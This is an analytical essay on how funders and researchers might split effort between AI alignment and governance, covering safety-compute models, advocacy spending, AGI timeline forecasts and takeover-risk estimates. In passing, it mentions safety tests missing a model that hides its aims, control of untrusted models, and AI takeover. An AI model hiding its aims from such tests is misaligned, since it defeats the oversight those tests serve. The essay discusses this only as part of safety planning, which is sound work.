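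Nobody can yet measure either level of risk. METR's existing assessment of the companies contains no numerical estimate, and any figure would depend heavily on the assessors' opinions. Better alignment research could narrow the range of reasonable opinion, for example by showing how often a test misses a model that is hiding its aims. Without such progress, officials would have no good grounds for ending a halt. They might extend it for decades, or end it under pressure when companies and voters lost patience.

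### Gan's model of early safety spending

Gan's November 2026 paper on safety research and computing power, an unreviewed working paper, gives a worked example of what research and regulation might achieve together. Its figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The scenario runs from when AI can do all of a company's programming to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers.

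The danger at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state risk of having AI at the current level, *k* is the step risk of making it more capable, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Because it multiplies everything else, a discovery that halves the danger today also halves it in every later month.

Safety knowledge grows at a speed proportional to

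½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5)

where *s* is the percentage of computing power spent on safety. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company also learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. At a 5 per cent share, the company halves the danger about every eight months, and at 15 per cent about every six.

A regulator then lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research continues at full speed throughout. The table shows the results of different ways of using the same allowance.

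| Safety share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout, with no loss to customers | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

Most of the 24-percentage-point improvement comes from spending more on safety, but about 7 points come from spending earlier. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the best schedule reduces it to 14 per cent.

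Early safety work is more effective because most of the danger comes late. AI speeds up its own development, so the company reaches the halfway point in capability only in month 15, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies beyond that point. A discovery that halved the danger would cut the total risk from 75 to 50 per cent if researchers made it on the first day, but only to 58 per cent if they made it in month 15. Customers also lose less when the company diverts chips to safety work early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then.

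### Which assumptions carry the result

The scenario assumes that safety research works. Gan set the research's productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a figure adapted from the AI Futures Project's example. His main case also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models stays fully useful for stronger ones. If that knowledge lost value as models became stronger, early spending would reduce the risk by less.

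An even more important assumption is that better AI makes capability research ten times faster but leaves safety research no more productive. Anyone who expects AI agents to do alignment research will find this odd. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before shifting spending later could make sense, and even that might not be enough. The assumption also explains why he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about when to slow down. His regulator slows capability research mostly early on, so that knowledge has longer to build up before every later stage. The AI Futures Project would rather save the delay for later, when the danger is greatest and more capable AIs can help with alignment.

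Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the final milestone, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same allowance leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent. Safety research then only delays catastrophe, unless it keeps improving fast enough to outpace the danger.

Nor is it clear that the computing power for alignment research should come from customers' share. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and halving the research share would postpone the end by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's calculation, slowing capability research becomes the better choice once it takes up more than about 64 per cent of computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026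 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so it doesn't prove that research is above the threshold, but Gan concludes from those accounts that the computing power should come from capability research.

A regulator willing to give up six times as much service, and to slow research as well, could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 21 per cent. Reducing it much further would require either making customers give up still more service or breaking the scenario's other limit, which allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late in case a rival catches up. A 21 per cent risk would fail all of the proposed tests for ending a halt.

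Gan makes large assumptions about the regulator. It supervises a single company, which has no aims of its own, and it can see and enforce how all computing power is used. Among the possibilities he tests, uncertainty about how productive safety research is makes little difference to which fixed rule is best, but uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capability can add almost 6 percentage points of risk. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety work that advances capability from safety work that doesn't.

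The best schedule also gives more than a third of computing power to safety from the first month. The auditors would therefore have to be trained, and the rules in force, before AI could do all of a company's programming. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone. If it happens in 2040, governments will have another decade or more to prepare, but a regulator that starts hiring only when the milestone arrives could still miss the months when using computing power for safety does the most good.

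## Whether money and people can move between alignment and governance

An auditor who has to tell safety research from capability research needs much the same training as an alignment researcher, so when a regulator hires a good auditor, the field may lose a researcher. By contrast, a machine-learning researcher who leaves alignment to lobby senators may be bad at it. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, sammyboiz mentions that effective altruists' advantage lies in technical work, but doesn't take this into account in the argument.

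Whether an alignment researcher should move into lobbying depends partly on how good she would be at it. Suppose she would be a tenth as effective as a professional lobbyist. Moving her helps only if the professional does more than ten times as much good as she does now. If a funder can hire the professional instead, nobody has to leave alignment, and the two kinds of work compete only for money.

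### How many people and how much money

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety organisations had about 300 people doing technical work and 100 doing non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated that both groups had grown, the non-technical one much faster. Also in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He separated those who study policies from those who try to get them adopted.

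| What the estimate covers | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety staff | 2025 | about 600 |
| Other AI safety staff, including policy and advocacy | 2025 | about 500 |
| Researchers on US AI governance | 2025 | about 200 |
| Advocates on US AI governance | 2025 | about 56 |
| All spending on AI safety | late 2024 | $100–200 million a year |
| All spending on AI safety | 2025 | $400 million to $2 billion a year |
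| Direct political advocacy on AI safety | 2025 | about $20 million a year |

The staff figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. Technical staff outnumber non-technical staff by about six to five, which is far from a hundred alignment researchers for every two people drafting treaties. If the growth rates McAleese found continued (21 per cent a year for technical staff and 30 per cent for the rest), technical staff would be in the minority by 2028. Advocates, however, are still few. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, although most of them would have had jobs even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety.

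McAleese's count leaves out many people whose employers aren't known for AI safety. A researcher at one centre told him the true number there was nearly double his, while someone at another thought only about a quarter of the 25 people he had listed there worked on relevant problems. He probably misses the most people at the AI companies, where he lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at "several thousand people" when researchers at companies and universities are included. If most of the missing people do technical work, the real ratio is well above six to five.

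Estimates of spending are less reliable. The lower figure for the total comes from *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an essay from late 2024. The higher figure and the figure for advocacy are both guesses by a former CAIP employee, who was 90 per cent confident that advocacy received between 1 and 15 per cent of the total.

Grant records are firmer evidence, but they are incomplete. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship, and about $37 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models. It also gave more than $1 million each to several policy institutes. Its public database shows only one notable grant to a group that can lobby without limit, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

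The guess of $20 million a year for advocacy is already out of date if it is meant to include election spending. In June 2026 Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Groups that favour strict AI rules spent more than $18 million on ads for him, according to Encode AI, which also supports such rules.

### What can move, and how easily

Philanthropic money moves most easily, though American tax law restricts how it can be used. A charity with 501(c)(3) status cannot support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying, but its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing directly to a candidate's campaign (Built In, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI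 Regulation Showdown in 2026*).

An American who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a charity saves about $340,000 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, she could give a lobbying group about $660,000. The lobbying group is the better choice only if a dollar does at least one and a half times as much good there. Money already in a private foundation is harder to move, because foundations face extra rules when they give to 501(c)(4) organisations and mostly avoid doing so. Foundations can still fund much governance work, including that of MIRI, which is a charity.

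People early in their careers can also go into either alignment or governance. In 2025 more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research and hardly any trained them for advocacy. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Many had presumably decided to do so before they applied, but a fellowship still affects which part of the field they enter. Funding an advocacy fellowship instead of another research fellowship might well produce more advocates and fewer researchers a few years later.

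Established specialists are much harder to move. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites MIRI's turn from technical research to outreach as a reason for others to do the same, but an organisation can change its aims faster than its staff can learn new skills. One reader of Green-Lowe's work noted that few people are talented at both AI research and political persuasion, so specialists' time is "mostly not fungible". Exceptions include researchers who could advise a legislator or work inside a regulator.

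A company can easily move computing power between research projects, but it can hardly move any into governance. If it did less alignment research, it would probably use the chips to build stronger models or serve customers. It could sell the computing time and spend the money on lobbying, but few companies would want to pay for stricter rules on themselves. Anthropic is a partial exception. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that none of the money be spent on the midterm elections.

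Public attention can grow without taking anything from research, and money can buy some of it, though getting people to watch a video is far from getting their votes. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

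Attention may also settle on a problem other than the one campaigners consider most important. Someone who votes on AI because of rising electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence. Campaigners have long feared that everyday worries would push extinction off the agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may instead lead people to take the risk of extinction seriously.

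### Should funders pay for more advocacy?

Green-Lowe argued in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (May 2025) that funders had their priorities backwards, since they were paying for about three governance researchers for every advocate. AI companies gain from releasing models early, while other people bear much of the risk. He thought researchers already understood this problem well enough and that changing it would take political effort. Dickens's review for the research group Rethink Priorities, *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, also found policy advocacy and communication neglected.

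Green-Lowe criticized governance research, but told one reader he had "no complaints at all" about technical research. He expected companies to adopt most good safety techniques without being forced to, a more optimistic view than many supporters of regulation hold. His argument can therefore justify moving money from policy papers to lobbying without changing alignment budgets.

One reply is that the field lacks people who can lobby well. Green-Lowe answered that people would learn to lobby mainly by doing it. He thought about four hours of training could teach most people to avoid partisan language, but accepted that building relationships with politicians would take far longer. He also wanted to recruit experienced political staff from outside the field. He suggested paying headhunters about a fifth of a new employee's salary and offering several years of guaranteed funding, because such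 staff often have families and mortgages. At least some such people are looking for AI safety jobs. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported seeing only one or two suitable ones in the past year or so.

Access to politicians may be scarcer than people to lobby them. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a second group asking for a meeting could take time from the first. But a good meeting can also make an office more willing to hold another, and CAIP held more than 400 meetings in two years. It then ran out of money and closed. A former employee blamed both funders' high standards for advocacy groups and CAIP's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly.

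The risk of backlash is the most serious objection, since a bad campaign can do harm, while a useless policy paper rarely does. Some readers of Green-Lowe's essay thought that working closely with the Biden administration had turned Republicans against AI safety rules. Others thought this opposition was weak and might not last. Green-Lowe's remedy was to support only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also argued that companies would fight any serious bill whenever it appeared, so waiting would not avoid opposition.

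In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and to spend some of their wealth on politics. He worries about how this money will be spent, because few organisations are ready to use it well. A group needs time to build a reputation and recruit trusted political staff. If a few similar groups receive most of the money, opponents can easily campaign against them all. Leicht would rather have many groups with different politics, even if they sometimes fought one another.

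Leicht gives the example of a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into stronger federal law, and in return overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears politicians will conclude that it is safer to propose nothing. He admits that he liked the draft, and the groups may be right that they can get a better deal later. Still, doubling their budgets would have paid for more opposition to this bill, which not every donor worried about AGI would want.

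The Bores race shows how hard it is to tell what political money achieves. Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost narrowly. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode AI's general counsel says that Bores had been polling in single figures and that anger at the industry's spending raised his support. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, so the two sides spent at least $26 million on a race between two supporters of AI regulation.

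In November, most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The losers included candidates supported by groups that want stricter rules (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these defeats are weak evidence about the influence of AI money. The two largest networks had also put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

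Voters may dislike the money whichever side it comes from. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that support from an AI-linked political committee would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). Groups that demand openness from AI companies are especially vulnerable to criticism if they hide their own donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes Public First Action for this. These concerns apply more to election spending than to quiet work such as drafting bills or briefing officials.

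### Asking for research money and regulation together

The late-2024 essay on funding and regulation argues that campaigners can ask governments for both. It uses a simple model in which progress on alignment is proportional to

*T* × √*N*

where *T* is the time available and *N* is the number of trained experts. If regulation doubled the time, the field could also train twice as many experts, and progress would be 2 × √2, or about 2.8 times as great. To get the same result without a delay, the field would need eight times as many experts. That might mean raising annual spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

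A delay might cost AI companies $5 trillion, by the essay's rough estimate, and they would fight it. An extra $1.4 billion a year is a small request compared with the American military budget of $800 billion. Campaigners therefore have good reason to ask for the money while also pushing for a delay, which they may not get.

The model probably overstates how much money would help. It accounts for diminishing returns, but in Soares's example, eight times as many researchers would still need at least 25 years. A government also couldn't find that many experts at short notice.

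One reader of the essay pointed out that research funding and regulation draw on different resources, so they compete instead for campaigners' effort. A campaigner who gets half an hour a year with a staffer may have to decide which to ask for first. But a single bill can contain both, as the Trahan–Obernolte draft did by combining binding rules with more money for the federal centre that works on AI standards.

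### Who has to choose

Funders face the choice between alignment and governance most directly, especially those whose money is not yet in a charity or foundation. They can compare the next alignment grant with the next lobbying grant, allowing for tax and the risk of backlash. If the new wealth Leicht expects arrives, good organisations may be scarcer than money. He suggests that future donors promise support early, so that organisations can start hiring before the money arrives. A funder who expects AGI in 2045 has more time to build good organisations and less reason to give a large sum to existing ones.

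Students also face the choice between alignment and governance if they could become good at either. An alignment researcher with ten years' experience usually doesn't, unless a government wants to hire her as an auditor or adviser. Her most likely alternative to alignment research may be a better-paid job making AI more capable.

Governments can afford to fund both alignment research and governance. CAIP estimated that its proposed regulator would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry another $1 billion a year. The regulator and $1.6 billion of alignment research would together take public money equal to about 0.2 per cent of the military budget. Staff would be harder to find than money, because the regulator and the research programme would both need people who understand advanced models.

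## How uncertainty about dates should divide the effort

Anyone who wants to postpone alignment research because AGI is far away needs a reason to believe it is. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

### What changed in November

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They published their conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into a single index, which has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to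 speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and that they attributed most of it to AI.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Under the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and expected this milestone sooner than his colleagues did, had given an even chance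 of reaching it before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Most of the group's simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of these calculations depend on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence for these dates than it seems. The group also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

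Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two and thinks developers should probably slow down now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. Mother Jones notes that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

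### How much the evidence supports

Outsiders can't check the most important step in the argument, the inference that AI caused the scores to rise. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that an increase in the computing power researchers use for experiments may also explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out training as the cause, but it did not rule out this increase. A company whose researchers became more productive would probably give them more chips to experiment with. If this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, then under one model, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without further help from AI.

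Tadepalli also doubts employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He infers a gain of about 1.3 times from this answer. Because OpenAI's researchers were comparing new AI with older AI, while Anthropic's staff were comparing AI with no AI, 1.3 times probably understates the total effect. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be somewhat larger.

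Even if AI does take over AI research in 2027, AGI might not follow quickly, and METR's evidence doesn't show whether it would. An AI could be very good at improving other AIs and still lack the data to learn most other jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that AI doing ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google completes much shorter tasks than the famous forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He can't run the same check on Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

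The November evidence is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of AGI in the next few years, but not to plan for 2027 alone. It does not support the claim that the danger has become less urgent.

### Different milestones, different dates

Other forecasts are much later, partly because they are about different things. In late July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed one date for "weakly general AI" and a later one for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues summarise their answers.

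| Forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
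| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines fully automate every job | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey and are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Two people who read different dates for AGI, such as 2028 and 2050, may therefore disagree less than they think. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people at the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

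Forecasters have not all moved steadily in one direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the researchers surveyed moved their date for machines that can do every task 13 years earlier. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later between 2023 and early 2026, while that of Ege Erdil, who had expected AI to take longer, moved earlier. Kokotajlo then moved back. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Apart from the November forecast, every date in the table is older than METR's report, so some may be out of date.

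The forecasts also differ in how they treat regulation. The AI Futures Project now predicts what would happen if developers went as fast as technically possible. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord complains that people often forecast what *could* happen instead of what *will*. But people planning a governance regime need to know what could happen, because the regime has to be in force before anyone could build AGI. A forecast of when AGI will arrive already includes the chance that governments delay it, so if the forecast is 2045 only because a treaty seems likely, it is not a reason to stop working on the treaty.

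### Why the likeliest date is not enough

A funder who believes AGI will most likely arrive in the 2030s should still consider other timelines. A project's leverage on a timeline is how much good it does if that timeline turns out to be true. To compare projects, the funder should add up each project's leverage across timelines, weighted by each timeline's probability.

Suppose one project would give companies a better monitoring method next year, and another would train researchers for ten years. The good each project does is measured in arbitrary units.

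| | AGI by 2028 | AGI from 2029 to 2038 | AGI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Good done by the monitoring project | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Good done by the training project | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the most likely timeline, the training project does slightly more good. But when all three timelines are weighted by probability, the monitoring project is worth 4.9 units and the training project 3.5, because monitoring does much more good if AGI arrives early. If the probabilities change to 10, 50 and 40 per cent, the monitoring project falls to 3.4 and the training project rises to 4.5. A longer timeline therefore changes which alignment work is best, but it does not show that people should do less of it.

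The best project shouldn't receive all the money, because its hundredth grant will do less good than its first. If everybody else is already preparing for AGI in 2028, a modest project aimed at 2040 may do more good than another one aimed at 2028.

People can usually switch from a plan for short timelines to one for long timelines more easily than the other way round. A researcher who prepares for AGI in 2028 can start a longer project if it hasn't arrived by then, but one who prepares for 2045 can't go back and do the urgent work if AGI comes early. This is a reason to do the urgent work first. It doesn't apply to research with many steps that must be done in order, because nobody can hurry that research later.

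Pessimism can push effort in the opposite direction. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If nothing can help on that timeline, then however likely it is, people should either try to delay AGI or concentrate on the cases where it arrives later anyway. Zvi favours slowing down to gain more time.

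### Forethought's estimates

In January 2026 Forethought tried to compare the leverage of work against AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of that work is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who argue about timelines usually consider only the reduction in risk. Forethought's two authors estimated how good the future would be by asking what else has to go right. Each cell below gives one author's estimate followed by the other's.

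| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reflect and bargain well enough to act on those values | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
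| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

Both authors think the future is most promising if AGI arrives in 2035. An earlier arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power during a sudden jump in AI's abilities. A later one makes it more likely that China leads, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is much more likely in China than in the United States. Their view of China is a large part of why they rate 2045 below 2035, and many readers will dispute it.

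According to Forethought, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more in 2035 than in 2045. The 90 per cent figure seems to come from an arithmetic error. The note gives the first author's overall figure for 2045 as 14 per cent, but the four estimates multiply to about 16 per cent. Correcting this reduces the 90 per cent to about 75 per cent and leaves the order of the three dates unchanged.

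Suppose a researcher could reduce the chance of takeover by one percentage point if the date is 2035. Leaving aside which date is likelier, she should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the chance by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. Few others could become useful in time, and many of these experienced people already work with the leading AI companies. They may have much less influence if a government or a Chinese company takes the lead later.

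Money is harder to use quickly. A funder could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can keep under control. Forethought therefore concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has most leverage if the date is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best suited to the short end of that range and funding to the long end. It concludes that work to improve a future without AI takeover, for example by preventing coups, has most leverage if the date is more than 10 years away.

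The paper expresses little confidence in its numbers and describes many of them as guesses. It says that making the same estimates "on a different day" could easily have put 2027 ahead of 2035. Its main point is that reducing takeover risk is worth more when the rest of the future is likely to go well, and that point doesn't depend on the estimates.

Forethought's comparison also does not settle how to divide effort between alignment and governance, because both can reduce the chance of takeover. It does suggest that an alignment researcher with access to a leading company, or a policy expert whom today's officials trust, should use that access or trust now. A foundation that employs neither may do better to build organisations for the 2030s.

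### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Most of those experts also have broad forecasts, which others reduce to a single year.

He illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast, made before the November update, of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It gave a 28 per cent chance of this happening during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent during later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. By November, Kokotajlo's group was giving 35 to 65 per cent for essentially the same milestone before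 2028, and a forecast that can change this much within a year is a weak basis for a ten-year plan.

Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient date, and against waiting for the uncertainty to disappear. By the time people can agree on when AGI will arrive, it may be so close that only blunt, hurried responses are possible. Officials who want proof before they begin work on a treaty may therefore start too late.

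Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AGI arriving in the next few years. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may instead be doing too little work that pays off slowly, such as training students in alignment or governance, or rising to a senior government job. He admits that he can't see everything they are working on.

A book takes about five years to have much effect, and in March Ord put the chance that AI would transform the world sooner at one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduced the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines and because fewer people work on AI risk now than will later.

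In the interview that Wiblin published in August, Ord conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. On the November forecasts, the loss would be at least 35 to 65 per cent for a project that has to finish before AI overtakes top experts. A project that would do ten times as much good as the best quick alternative would still be the better choice as long as its chance of finishing too late was below 90 per cent. But few projects are that much better, and people tend to be optimistic about their own.

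Ord wants some people to specialise in AGI arriving in the next two years and others in AGI arriving in the 2040s. Together they would cover the whole range, and no one would have to balance every possible date within one career. Someone who expects AGI soon may also be well placed to work on a slow project. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical alternative in case today's alignment methods fail completely. He also calls for a slowdown that would give such work more time.

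A campaign that depends on one date can lose credibility when the date passes. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027 because many people heard about the AI Futures Project's scenario for that year, often as a firm prediction. Campaigners for a treaty would be wiser to say that AGI could arrive in 2027 and that governments should be ready. That statement will still have been true if AGI arrives in 2035.

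### How much to spend this year

A funder also has to decide how much to save. In a very simple model, savings grow by 5 per cent a year above inflation, and any money left when AGI arrives is useless. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, a dollar saved until next year is worth on average

1.05 × (1 − *h*)

Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.4 per cent a year. At that rate the saved dollar is worth almost exactly one dollar, so the funder gains or loses almost nothing by waiting a year. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, the saved dollar is worth $1.03. If the chance of AGI by the end of next year is 35 to 65 per cent, the saved dollar is worth between 37 and 68 cents, and the funder should spend as much as good projects can absorb.

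Recruitment could be a better use of money than immediate research. Forethought reports that effective altruism has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If spending on recruitment produced returns that high, it would be the better choice as long as the yearly chance of AGI was below roughly 9 to 20 per cent. That assumption is generous, because the movement might have grown without the money and new recruits need time before they can contribute much.

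The model leaves out nearsightedness, which favours saving, and serial depth, which favours spending early. It also treats *h* as fixed, although governance spending can change it. If a campaign won a halt that reduced the yearly chance of AGI from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, everyone's savings would become more valuable, including money set aside for alignment. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has a reason to fund governance early, provided the campaign has a real chance of success.

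### Comparing a point of alignment with a point of governance

Let *g* be the chance that a lasting regime comes in time, and *a* the chance that alignment succeeds without one. People survive if there is a regime, or if there isn't one and alignment succeeds anyway, so the chance of survival is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *a*

If *g* is 20 per cent and *a* is 30 per cent, the chance of survival is 44 per cent. Raising *a* by one percentage point helps only when there is no regime, so it adds 1 − *g*, or 0.8 points, to the chance of survival. Raising *g* by one point helps only when alignment would have failed, so it adds 1 − *a*, or 0.7 points, slightly less than raising *a* does.

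If *g* is now 50 per cent and *a* is 40 per cent, survival is 70 per cent likely. Another point of *a* adds 0.5 points to that and another point of *g* adds 0.6, so a one-point gain in governance now helps more.

The rule is to add effort to whichever of alignment and governance is already more likely to succeed, even though people usually want to strengthen the weakest defence. Extra alignment work adds less when a governance regime is likely, because much of it protects people whom the regime would have protected anyway. A longer timeline would probably raise both chances of success, but it favours governance only if it makes *g* larger than *a*.

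### If the regime might collapse

This formula assumes the regime never fails. Suppose instead that it has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing before alignment is ready, which would leave people as they were without it. With *g* at 50 per cent and *a* at 40, the chance that a regime comes and lasts is only 35 per cent. A point of *a* now adds 0.65, because alignment matters both when the regime fails and when it never arrives. A point of *g* adds 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. A point of *a* therefore adds more again, and in this example it does so whenever the chance of collapse is above about 9 per cent.

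Even a regime that collapses can be useful if people do research while it lasts. If the halt lasted long enough to raise the chance of successful alignment from 40 to 60 per cent, a point of *g* would add 0.48. If developers instead stockpiled chips and resumed so fast that the chance fell to 20 per cent, a point of *g* would add only 0.36.

### Different dates and different costs

Both *g* and *a* depend on when AGI becomes buildable. All the chances in the table below are invented. The last two columns show how much raising *g* or *a* by one percentage point would add to the chance of survival.

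| AGI buildable around | Probability | *g* | *a* | Value of a point of *a* | Value of a point of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2035 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
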